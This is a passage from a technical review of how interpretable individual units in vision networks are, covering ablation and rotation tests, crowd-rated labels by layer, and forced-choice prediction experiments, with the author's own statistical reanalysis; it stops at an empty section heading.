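The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching them off reduced that accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 scene types only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 and switching off the other 492 left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7%, while overall accuracy fell to 2.1%. The units were ranked on the training images and the effect of removing them was measured on different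 ones, so the ranking did not simply fit the test set.

The pattern held for other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing all the others lowered it by only 3.6 points. This may help explain an earlier result, discussed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that removing units selective for one class did no more harm to overall accuracy than removing other units, because damage to one class barely changes an average over hundreds.

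The experiment shows that the network depends on these units, but not that their names are right. Removing the "snow" unit would harm the recognition of ski resorts just as much if the unit responded to any smooth white surface. Units that were among the four most important for many scenes tended to have higher IoU scores, which gives the names some support. The test covers only the last convolutional layer, so it doesn't show whether the colour and texture detectors in earlier layers matter in the same way.

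### The rotation test

All these counts are based on the assumption that single units are the right place to look for concepts. An earlier study found no difference in how easily people could interpret individual units and random combinations of units. If that were true in general, any other set of combinations should match about as many concepts as single units do.

Bau and colleagues tested this with a random rotation of conv5 in the network trained on scenes. Two units are enough to show the principle. Suppose unit A responds to dogs and unit B to grass. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with two mixtures:

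- P = 0.71 × A + 0.71 × B
- Q = 0.71 × B − 0.71 × A

The rotation loses no information, because A equals 0.71 × P − 0.71 × Q, and a similar sum recovers B. But P responds to both dogs and grass, so its active region overlaps less with either label. In a random rotation of 256 units, each new unit mixes all the old ones, with typical weights of about 1/16, and usually no single concept dominates.

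The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. When Bau and colleagues rotated the layer gradually, the number of unique detectors fell as the rotation increased. A network that first reverses the rotation would classify every image as before. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that a network can learn from the rotated version directly. They kept the layers up to pool5 fixed and trained the later layers from scratch, reaching an accuracy of 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without it. They repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of unique detectors fell considerably in both.

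The result is good evidence that training aligns many concepts with single units, at least in conv5 and for the concepts in Broden. It also shows that the number of unique detectors depends both on this alignment and on whether the layer represents the concepts at all. The rotated layer holds the same information as the original but has four-fifths fewer unique detectors.

The same doubt applies to a difference between two layers. If conv3 matches fewer objects than conv5, it may contain less information about objects, or the information may be spread over many units, none of which passes the cut-off alone. Bau and colleagues rotated only conv5, so their test does not show how closely units in earlier layers align with concepts. One way to check is to search for weighted combinations of units that match a concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats such combinations as units.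 Until someone has done this search for both layers, the lower count shows only that fewer single units in conv3 match an object label.

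## Having raters check the labels, and comparing layers

The label with the highest IoU in a dictionary can still strike people as a poor description of what a unit responds to. Bau and colleagues therefore asked raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge both the automatic labels and descriptions written by people, for all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Zhou and colleagues later published the same results broken down by concept category. Raters accepted a larger share of the human descriptions in conv5 than in any other layer. Both papers suggest that this is because people recognise high-level concepts, such as objects, more easily than textures, but the breakdown by category gives little support to this explanation.

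### Three descriptions, one check and one vote

For each unit, three people each wrote a short phrase. Zhou and colleagues kept the most common phrase or, where people disagreed, the one whose writer was most confident. Raters then checked whether this phrase was valid. Units whose phrases passed counted as interpretable, and only those went on to the next stage.

In that stage, raters saw 15 images with the strongly activating patches highlighted and voted yes or no on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were the human descriptions, and others were the labels that Network Dissection had given to the same units. The phrases came in random order and raters did not know their origin, so they could not judge a label more harshly because a program had chosen it. Human consistency is the share of human descriptions that received a yes.

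### How the descriptions change with depth

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 (59%) | 126 (49%) | 247 (64%) | 258 (67%) | 194 (76%) |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
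| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours account for 63% of the interpretable units in conv1 and 6% in conv5, while the share of objects rises from 4% to 59%. The largest change is between conv2 and conv3, where objects go from 17% to 44% and parts first appear.

The table omits 494 of the 1,376 units because their descriptions failed the check, so their categories are unknown. But the shift from colours to objects between conv1 and conv5 would hold whatever those categories were. Even if all 62 missing units in conv5 were colour units, colours would make up 29% of that layer, compared with at least 38% of conv1. If all 39 missing units in conv1 were object units, objects would make up 43% of that layer, slightly less than the minimum of 45% in conv5.

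These counts do not independently confirm the 2014 study, because Zhou and colleagues took the human descriptions from it. They also have the same weakness, since patches from later layers are larger and show more. The sentences that other workers wrote for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* provide better independent support. For another AlexNet trained on scenes, adjectives fell from 27% of the words in conv1 descriptions to 18% in conv5, and nouns rose from 38% to 46%. This change is much more gradual than the one in the table, partly because people also use nouns for early units, as in "red objects".

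People described 23 of the 194 interpretable units in conv5 (12%) as textures, whereas textures made up more than a third of the detectors in MIT CSAIL's dictionary-based scores.

### Do people agree better about objects?

The next table shows the percentage of phrases that raters accepted. The first number in each cell is for human descriptions and the second for automatic labels.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
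|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All interpretable units | 82 / 37 | 76 / 56 | 83 / 54 | 82 / 59 | 91 / 71 |
| Colour | 92 / 44 | 80 / 53 | 82 / 55 | 84 / 42 | 100 / 67 |
| Texture | 68 / 26 | 81 / 58 | 83 / 42 | 81 / 54 | 96 / 39 |
| Material | – | 50 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 78 / 89 | 100 / 75 |
| Part | – | – | 92 / 85 | 94 / 71 | 88 / 75 |
| Object | 50 / 0 | 68 / 59 | 84 / 57 | 83 / 65 | 90 / 75 |
| Scene | – | 25 / 50 | 67 / 53 | 71 / 29 | 81 / 86 |

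In conv5, raters accepted 100% of the colour descriptions and 96% of the texture descriptions, but 90% of those for objects and 81% of those for scenes. Bau and colleagues write that the high human consistency in this layer suggests people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects and parts than on the shapes and textures of lower layers. If so, objects should also score higher than colours and textures within conv5, but they score lower.

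A simple calculation, which neither paper makes, shows how much the growing number of object units could contribute. Suppose that raters accepted each category as often as they did in conv5, but that the layer had conv1's mix of 36 colour units, 19 texture units and 2 object units. They would then accept 36 × 100% + 19 × 96% + 2 × 90% = 56 of the 57 descriptions, or 98%. The same calculation for the other layers gives:

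| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consistency, as measured | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| With conv5's acceptance rates and this layer's mix | 98% | 96% | 93% | 92% | 91% |

Human consistency rose with depth because raters accepted a larger share of descriptions within the same category. For example, acceptance of texture descriptions rose from 68% in conv1 to 96% in conv5. If only the mix of categories had changed, human consistency would have fallen from 98% to 91%.

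The 98% figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on just twelve colour units in conv5. Even if the true acceptance rate for such units were 78%, raters would accept all twelve about 5% of the time. Using 78% for colours would lower the 98% to 84%. Combining the last three layers is safer because they have more units. Across those layers, raters accepted 84% of the 234 descriptions of colours and textures and 86% of the 350 descriptions of objects. So the evidence does not show that colours and textures are easier to agree on than objects, but it also gives no sign of a sizeable advantage for objects.

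Zhou and colleagues single out textures as particularly hard to label. This is true of conv1, where raters rejected six of the 19 texture descriptions, but in conv2 to conv4 they accepted between 81% and 83% of texture descriptions, close to the average for those layers.

### How many votes, and how much noise

Neither paper states how many people voted on each phrase, but each phrase almost certainly contributed a single yes or no, either from one rater or from a majority. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of units, and the category counts they imply add up to the layer totals. For example, raters accepted 78% of the descriptions of the nine material units in conv4, which is seven out of nine. If each unit had received three votes and the result were the average of all 27, it could just as easily have been 74% or 81%, neither of which corresponds to a whole number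 of units.

This makes it possible to estimate the sampling error. In conv1, 47 of 57 descriptions received a yes, and in conv5, 176 of 194. The standard error of the difference is

√(p(1 − p)(1/57 + 1/194))

where p is the share of yes results in both layers together, which is 223/251 = 0.89. The standard error is 4.7 percentage points. The observed difference of 8.3 points divided by 4.7 gives a z-score of 1.7. If the two layers had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time. The comparison of conv1 with conv5, which is the one that matters most for the layered picture, is therefore inconclusive.

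The other layers have more interpretable units, so their comparisons are more precise. Conv5 differs from conv2 with a z-score of 3.6, from conv3 with 2.3 and from conv4 with 2.6. However, five layers allow ten comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. A common correction for ten comparisons requires a z-score of about 2.8, which only the difference between conv2 and conv5 reaches. The first four layers show no steady rise.

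Even these z-scores may be too high, because they assume independent votes. Workers on Mechanical Turk usually complete many tasks in a row. If one strict rater judged a third of the conv1 phrases, that rater's strictness would lower the whole layer's score. A study can guard against this by giving every rater phrases from all layers and by reporting results for each rater.

### The automatic labels

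Raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in conv1 and 71% in conv5. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 4.7). If conv5 had the same mix of categories as conv1 but kept its own acceptance rate in each category, raters would accept 58% of its labels. So about 13 points of the 34-point rise come from the change in mix, and the other 21 from higher acceptance within categories.

Bau and colleagues attribute the low score in conv1 to the dictionary, whose colours and textures suit only a minority of the units there. The results by category fit this explanation. For texture units in conv1, raters accepted 68% of the human descriptions but only 26% of the automatic labels. In conv5, the figures were 96% and 39%. Broden's texture words evidently do not cover what people see in these patches.

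Raters accepted 138 automatic labels in conv5, but only 99 units pass the IoU cut-off in MIT CSAIL's scores. If both counts refer to the same network, raters approved at least 39 labels that fall below the cut-off. This is plausible, because raters judged only 15 images per unit, while IoU is calculated from far more.

### Only validated units receive a score

Human consistency leaves out every unit whose description failed the initial check. *GAN Dissection* (2018) shows the effect of such a filter. It examined 512 units of a network that generates pictures of living rooms. Between five and nine people described each unit in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". A second set of raters then judged those 201 words, and a majority accepted each one, so consistency was 100%. The other 311 units did not count towards that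 figure.

The filter in the AlexNet study was weaker, and the share of units that passed it differed by layer, from 49% in conv2 to 76% in conv5. Raters also answered almost the same question in the filter as in the later vote. Human consistency is therefore close to the probability that a description gets a second yes after a first, and rater error alone can make this probability vary between layers.

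To see how, one needs an estimate of how often raters make mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured this on Mechanical Turk for five units with unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard". Nine workers judged each of 300 images, and their answers differed from ImageNet's own labels about 13% of the time. Suppose that raters in the AlexNet study also erred 13% of the time in every layer, and that a single vote decided each stage. If g is the share of all descriptions in a layer that truly fit, then:

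- the share that passes the first check is 0.87g + 0.13(1 − g);
- the share that passes both votes is 0.87²g + 0.13²(1 − g);
- human consistency is the second share divided by the first.

In conv2, 49% passed the first check, which implies that g is also about 49%. About 38% of all descriptions should then pass both votes, so human consistency should be 0.38 / 0.49 = 77%. The measured value is 76%.

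| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the first check | 59% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 76% |
| Human consistency predicted from a 13% error rate | 81% | 77% | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Human consistency, as measured | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

The prediction is within two points of the measurement in each of the first four layers. In conv5 the measured value is six points higher than predicted, or about 2.2 standard errors. The close fit in the earlier layers may be partly luck, since the error rate comes from a different task, in which workers looked for a concept in single images. Still, it shows that the observed differences among the first four layers could arise even if raters were equally reliable in all of them, because some layers start out with more poor descriptions.

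This makes the share of units that pass the first check more informative than human consistency, although both papers interpret human consistency and use the first check only as a filter. The share is 59% in conv1 and 76% in conv5 (z = 3.0), which suggests that late units are easier to describe. But this result depends on the test, since the pass rate in the 2014 study was about the same in every layer.

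More votes per phrase would help separate poor descriptions from careless raters. Oikarinen and colleagues compare three ways of combining votes: the average, the majority, and a calculation using Bayes' rule that accounts for the error rate and how likely a yes was to begin with. Suppose that 80% of phrases fit and raters err 13% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a phrase that receives one no still has a 37% chance of fitting, while one that receives two has an 8% chance. Asking a second person about the rejected phrases would therefore be cheap and remove much of the doubt.

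Oikarinen and colleagues found that two raters per image were usually enough, because the money was better spent on more images. But conv1 has only 96 units, so once raters have judged them all, a study of that layer can gain precision only by collecting more votes or by training the network again and repeating the study.

### Why conv5 might still score higher

Even allowing for noise and selection, the score in conv5 is somewhat higher than expected. Patch size may be one reason, since patches from later layers are larger and give raters more to look at, whatever the category. But size can't be the whole explanation, because human consistency is no higher in conv2 than in conv1, even though pool2 fields cover about four times the area of pool1 fields.

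Another possibility is that the patches that most strongly activate a conv5 unit are more alike than those for a conv1 unit. A conv5 unit that people call "red" may respond to red and little else, while a conv1 unit with the same label may respond to red next to green and only sometimes to plain red. This would be a real difference in consistency between the layers, unrelated to people's ability to recognise objects.

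The other phrases in the task may also have influenced the raters, who rejected 63% of the automatic labels in conv1 and 29% in conv5. If they worked through one layer at a time, they saw many more poor labels in conv1. This could have made them more suspicious of the human descriptions there, or more generous, since a mediocre phrase looks better beside a bad one.

A later study, *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), found a different pattern across layers. It labelled units automatically using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For each unit, the program chose from 20,000 common English words the one that best fitted the unit's responses. In an experiment added after publication, three raters per unit looked at the ten images that activated it most strongly and rated their agreement with the word from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Oikarinen and Weng chose 200 units per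 layer at random, or all units in smaller layers, without first removing the hard ones.

| Average rating | conv1 | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (trained on scenes) | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| ResNet-50 (trained on objects) | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |

In both networks the first layer scored highest, and the ratings fell until layer3, then partly recovered in layer4, the last group of convolutional layers. In an earlier, smaller test, where two evaluators judged 50 units per layer, conv1 also scored highest in both networks. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the earliest and latest layers have clear concepts, while those in between are harder to describe. This contradicts the view that people have more trouble with low-level concepts.

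The networks differ from AlexNet, and their labels also come from a different source, which has a large effect on the ratings. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* reports ratings of four sets of labels for the same units of ResNet-50. The average was 3.14 for Network Dissection's labels and 4.15 for those from the paper's own method. That one-point gap is about twice the largest gap between layers in the *CLIP-Dissect* ratings. A layer may therefore score well because the labelling method suits it.

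A high rating doesn't guarantee that the label belongs to the right category either. CLIP-Dissect labelled one conv1 unit in ResNet-152 "underwater", but Oikarinen and Weng think it probably responds to blue. People who described the unit made the same mistake. Raters who see underwater photographs are likely to accept the label, and the unit would then count as evidence of a scene concept in the first layer.

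### Why a share of yes votes is not agreement

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 phrases and each accepts 91. If they reject the same nine, they agree on all 100. If their rejections don't overlap, they agree on only 82. The share of yes votes is 91% in both cases. Calculating inter-rater agreement requires separate answers from at least two people for the same phrase. The published AlexNet results contain one answer per phrase, so they do not show how well raters agreed in any layer.

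Raw agreement can be misleading as well. If two raters each accepted 91% of phrases at random, without looking at the images, they would both say yes 0.91 × 0.91 = 83% of the time and both say no 0.09 × 0.09 = 1% of the time. They would agree about 84% of the phrases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The following example compares two invented layers with 100 phrases each.

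| | Layer A: most phrases fit | Layer B: half the phrases fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 86 | 45 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 4 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 84% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.80 |

For layer A, kappa is (0.90 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84), which comes to 0.39 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The raters disagree about ten phrases in each layer, but kappa is only half as high in layer A. When nearly every phrase is good, raters have few chances to show that they can recognise a bad one. A low kappa in conv5 could therefore mean that the descriptions are excellent or that the raters are careless. A study that compares layers should report kappa, raw agreement and the share of yes votes.

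In the smaller *CLIP-Dissect* test, the evaluators could answer yes, maybe or no. They gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units, and one said yes and the other no for 2.4%. For the rest, one said maybe and the other said yes or no. This is fairly reassuring, but calculating kappa would require knowing how often each evaluator gave each answer. The percentages also cover all the layers together.

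### Adding labels that are known to be wrong

Decoy labels address the shortage of bad phrases. For some units, raters see a phrase that belongs to another unit, mixed in with the genuine ones. The share of decoys they accept shows how lenient they are. If raters accept 91% of genuine descriptions, that is strong evidence for the descriptions when they accept only 10% of decoys, but much of the 91% reflects leniency when they accept 60%. The planted images in the 2014 study tested only whether workers could reject an image, not whether they could reject a name.

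In the AlexNet study, raters rejected nearly two-thirds of the automatic labels in conv1, so they were evidently not accepting everything. But nobody knows which of these labels were wrong, so the rejections can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Oikarinen and Weng included decoys by replacing the labels of ten units per layer with random words from their list of 20,000. The decoys received an average rating of 2.61, compared with 3.57 for the real labels. A random word should almost never describe ten images chosen for what they have in common, so the decoys should have scored close to 1. Oikarinen and Weng attribute the high decoy score to noise in the ratings. If a worthless label scores 2.61, the real labels scored only about one point higher, and the half-point difference between the best and worst layers of ResNet-50 looks larger against that one-point gap than against the full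 scale.

Comparing layers requires decoys that are equally difficult in each one. Random words are too easy, because anyone can reject "parliament" for a set of blue patches. Phrases from other units in the same layer are more realistic, but their difficulty varies by layer. In conv1, where 36 of the 57 interpretable units are colour units, a decoy borrowed from another unit may be correct. In conv5 the descriptions are more varied, and a decoy such as "bed" for a set of aeroplanes is obviously wrong. One solution is to take each decoy from the same category as the correct label, so that "blue" replaces "green" and "bus" replaces "car", and to have someone check that the decoy doesn't also fit.

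Each layer also needs enough decoys to estimate how often raters accept them in that layer. With ten decoys, a true acceptance rate of 30% could easily come out anywhere from 10% to 60%. With 100, the range narrows to roughly 21% to 39%, which is narrow enough to notice if raters are much more generous in one layer than in another.

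## Asking people to predict which image activates a unit

Naming and voting depend on words, so a unit that responds to a consistent pattern with no common name may score badly. The forced-choice task avoids words by showing participants images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then asking them which of two new images activates it strongly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced this test for the intermediate layers of a network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

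### How a trial works

The researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network and rank them by the unit's average response over its activation map. Each trial shows nine of the lowest-ranked images on the left of the screen and nine of the highest-ranked on the right. Between them are two new images, the queries, one from each end of the ranking. The participant picks the query they think belongs with the images on the right and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.

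Someone who guesses is right half the time. If participants recognise the pattern in a share k of the trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 80% therefore means they recognised it in about 60% of trials.

Accuracy is high when the strongly activating images share a visible feature that the weakly activating ones lack. Participants don't have to know the feature's name, or even that the task concerns a neural network. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants only that one set contained the "favorite images" of a computer program. Two people may pick the same photograph of a yellow tram, one because it is yellow and the other because it is a tram. The task therefore does not show whether people could name what a unit responds to, or whether they would agree on the name.

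Ranking images by the average response also means that people see the whole image in the forced-choice task, whatever the layer. In the 2014 naming study, workers saw only the active region of each image, which is very small in early layers, so patch size increased with depth. An early unit that responds to thin stripes will probably rank photographs covered in stripes highest, since every responding position raises the average. Such photographs are much easier to judge than tiny patches, but participants can't see which part of an image activates the unit.

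### Photographs and synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues tested Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet, an ImageNet-trained network whose layers form nine modules. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units, five from each module. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images from feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. A third condition had no reference images.

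Accuracy was 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50% with neither. Participants also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. In another experiment, 23 people judged 80 units, and the 13 lay participants did about as well as the ten experts. The number of reference images mattered more than expertise. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. With synthetic images, it was 64% and 72%. Accuracy thus depends on the type and number of reference images as well as the unit, so results are only comparable when these are the same.

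Accuracy was fairly high in most modules, for both low-level and high-level patterns, and photographs helped more than synthetic images in most of them. Borowski and colleagues plot the results for each module without giving the values, and they report no rise with depth. However, five units and ten people give only 50 answers per module for each kind of reference image. At an accuracy of 92%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so two modules would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. A moderate rise or fall with depth could easily go undetected.

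The reference images for units that people found easy seemed to show clear object parts or shapes, while those for difficult units were varied or had no recognisable theme. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants chose correctly, and could not explain why. This suggests that people can sometimes choose correctly without recognising what the unit responds to.

### Nine networks of different sizes

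In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, and 76,000 passed the quality checks. The researchers drew 84 units from each network by choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that late layers, which usually have more units, would not dominate the sample. Thirty people judged each unit.

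The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images. Neither a larger network nor a larger training set made units easier to understand. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all nine networks, and none did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Two newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, did worse.

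Zimmermann and colleagues also averaged accuracy across the units in each layer and correlated this average with the layer's position in the network. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy always rises from one layer to the next, and −1 that it always falls.

| Network | Correlation of accuracy with depth | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT | 0.64 | yes |
| CLIP ResNet | 0.39 | yes |
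| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | no |
| ViT | 0.26 | no |
| DenseNet | 0.17 | no |
| ResNet | 0.16 | no |
| Robust ResNet | 0.09 | no |
| ConvNeXt | −0.09 | no |
| WideResNet | −0.16 | no |

Accuracy clearly rises with depth only in the two CLIP networks. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make late layers easier to understand and early ones harder. But CLIP networks also learn from text, which may matter as much as the amount of data.

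For the other seven networks, the evidence is too weak to rule out a trend. With about 40 layers, roughly the number sampled in ResNet-50, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.45. Each layer's average also comes from only a few units, which tends to push the measured correlation towards zero.

The task was deliberately easy, because the queries came from the extreme ends of the ranking. When Zimmermann and colleagues took queries from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, accuracy dropped sharply for both networks they retested. With synthetic reference images, accuracy fell almost to chance. The units that were easiest with extreme queries were not reliably the easiest with less extreme ones.

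### A program in place of participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program tuned to human judgements that rates how similar two images look.

For each query, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating reference images and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the query that really does activate the unit strongly and Δ₋ for the other. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

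p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5, and α sets how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5. Suppose that the correct query has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong images and 0.3 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ is 0.3. If the other query scores 0.35 and 0.40, Δ₋ is −0.05. The difference is 0.35, which is positive, so the program favours the correct query. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

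The researchers chose α using 5% of the units that people had judged. Across all the judged units, the score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy. Each unit has only about 30 human answers, so even a perfect score would not be expected to correlate above about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on units that people had not judged, picking the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The 236 people who then did the task were most accurate on the highest-scoring units and least accurate on the lowest-scoring ones.

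DreamSim solves most trials from overall visual similarity alone, without describing what the images have in common. High human accuracy therefore does not prove that participants formed an idea of what the unit responds to.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score starts high in the early layers, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily after that and drops again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, depth and score correlate at 0.85. This figure overstates how well depth predicts a particular layer's score, because the researchers sorted layers into 30 groups by depth and correlated the group averages, which hides most of the variation. Wider layers also scored higher, and late layers in convolutional networks usually have more units, so some of the rise may be due to width rather than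 depth.

A similarity measure may also match human answers better in some layers than in others. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that an older measure, LPIPS, matched human answers about ResNet-50 well in the first two of the network's four blocks, but less well in the last two. DreamSim may not have this weakness, but the correlation of 0.80 doesn't show whether it does, because it pools units from all layers.

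### Single units and combinations of units

A late unit may be hard to understand because it responds to several unrelated things. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested whether combinations of units are easier to understand than single ones, and whether the difference grows with depth. (They cite the 2023 study as evidence that scale improves interpretability, which is the opposite of what it found.)

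The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed 15,720 responses, 40 from each of the 393 participants who passed the attention checks. Each participant judged either single units or combinations. The 80 single units came from 43 layers of ResNet-50, which they grouped into the network's four blocks, layer1 to layer4.

To find a combination related to a unit, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated the unit most strongly and recorded how the entire layer responded to them. This gives a table of numbers, A, with a row for each image and a column for each unit in the layer. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

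A ≈ Z × Dᵀ, with no negative numbers in Z or D

D contains ten patterns of activity across the units, and Z gives the amount of each pattern in each image. Because the patterns cannot cancel each other out, each tends to involve relatively few units.

Suppose a unit responds to both dogs' faces and car wheels. Photographs of dogs will also activate units for fur and ears, while photographs of wheels will activate units for metal and circles. These are different patterns of activity, so the factorisation can separate them. From the ten patterns, Colin and colleagues chose the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. They then ranked 2,900 images by how strongly each one activated this pattern and built the trials from that ranking.

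People were more accurate with combinations than with single units in all three experiments, and the advantage grew with depth. The text gives numbers for only some of the layer4 accuracies, and charts show the results for the other blocks. In the first and third columns of the table, the accuracy for combinations is the single-unit accuracy plus the reported gap. Values marked "about" are estimates that assume people were roughly as accurate with combinations in the second experiment as in the other two.

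| Accuracy in layer4 | Original task | Object classes matched | Classes matched, some synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 80.2% | about 71% | 68.3% |
| Combinations | 88.4% | about 88% | 87.2% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 8.2 | 17.1 | 18.9 |

The advantage depends on how the researchers choose among the ten patterns. When Colin and colleagues used the pattern that was most often the strongest across all 2,900 images, accuracy was 81%, which was not significantly different from accuracy for single units (p = 0.16). They ran the task with both versions before deciding which to keep, so a replication that fixes the choice in advance would be more convincing.

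### When the object class gives the answer away

The second experiment addressed a flaw in the original task. Suppose a late unit responds to fish scales. All nine of its strongly activating images will show fish, and the weakly activating ones might show dogs. If one query shows a fish and the other a dog, participants can choose the fish without noticing the scales. The same choice would be correct if the unit responded to fins or water. Colin and colleagues call this a semantic bias, because participants can answer from the kind of object in the picture.

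The bias should be strongest in late layers, where units tend to respond strongly to some object classes and hardly at all to others. An early unit for blue might have a fish, a car and a bird among its top images, so knowing an image's class would do little to help people predict whether it activates the unit. Accuracy could therefore rise with depth just because the shortcut becomes more useful.

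To reduce the bias, Colin and colleagues controlled the object classes of the images using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from specific to general. When the classes match closely, participants are less able to rely on them and must look for the feature itself. The researchers could not match every trial equally closely, so they graded the match at three levels.

The results resembled those of the original task, except that accuracy for single units in layer4 fell sharply, and the gap between single units and combinations in that block grew from 8.2 to 17.1 points. However, neither accuracy nor the advantage of combinations differed significantly between the two experiments. The statistical tests covered all four blocks together, so they could have missed an effect limited to layer4. But with 80 units across four blocks, a few unusually hard units could also produce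 a drop of this size.

In the third experiment, Colin and colleagues kept the class matching and replaced four of the nine images on each side with synthetic ones. Accuracy was lower overall than in the second experiment, and lowest for single units in layer4. So once the object class was less helpful, single units showed no sign of becoming easier to understand towards the end of the network. Accuracy for the combinations in layer4 stayed at about 87%, so participants could still find common patterns there.

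Participants may also have been looking for the wrong kind of pattern. The nine practice trials illustrated "checkerboard", "veiny", "green", "round", "blue", "rough fur", "yellow", "straight lines" and "magenta". None of these is an object, so the practice may have encouraged people to look for colours and textures. Practice trials with an equal number of objects and parts would avoid this.

### Choosing by elimination

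Participants can also find the right answer by ruling out the wrong one. If the weakly activating images all show ears of corn and so does one of the queries, the other query must be correct, whatever the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. Accuracy was still 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

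In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 more than 26. But a higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. If participants recognise the pattern in a share k of trials and otherwise do as well as the baseline b, accuracy is k + (1 − k)b. This gives k = 58% for ResNet-50 and 57% for ViT-B/32, practically a tie.

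The same problem affects comparisons between layers. If weakly activating images are more alike in late layers, elimination will work better there and inflate accuracy. The control experiment has only one baseline per network, so it can't correct for this difference between layers. A study comparing layers would need to repeat the control for units in each layer.

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice. Participants saw images that strongly activate a feature, with the active regions highlighted, and then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in writing. The features were combinations of units found by sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activity using only a few combinations at a time. Among six vision transformers, those whose features people located more accurately also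 received more similar descriptions from different people (r = 0.82). This suggests that prediction and agreement on wording are related, at least for averages over whole networks, but six networks are very few. All the features came from the end of each network, so the experiment provides no evidence about depth.

Relying on one automatic score for such combinations is also risky. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that established scores for sparse autoencoders in vision models did not correlate with one another or with a further automatic score that the researchers validated in a user study.

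### Why accuracy can fall while objects become more common

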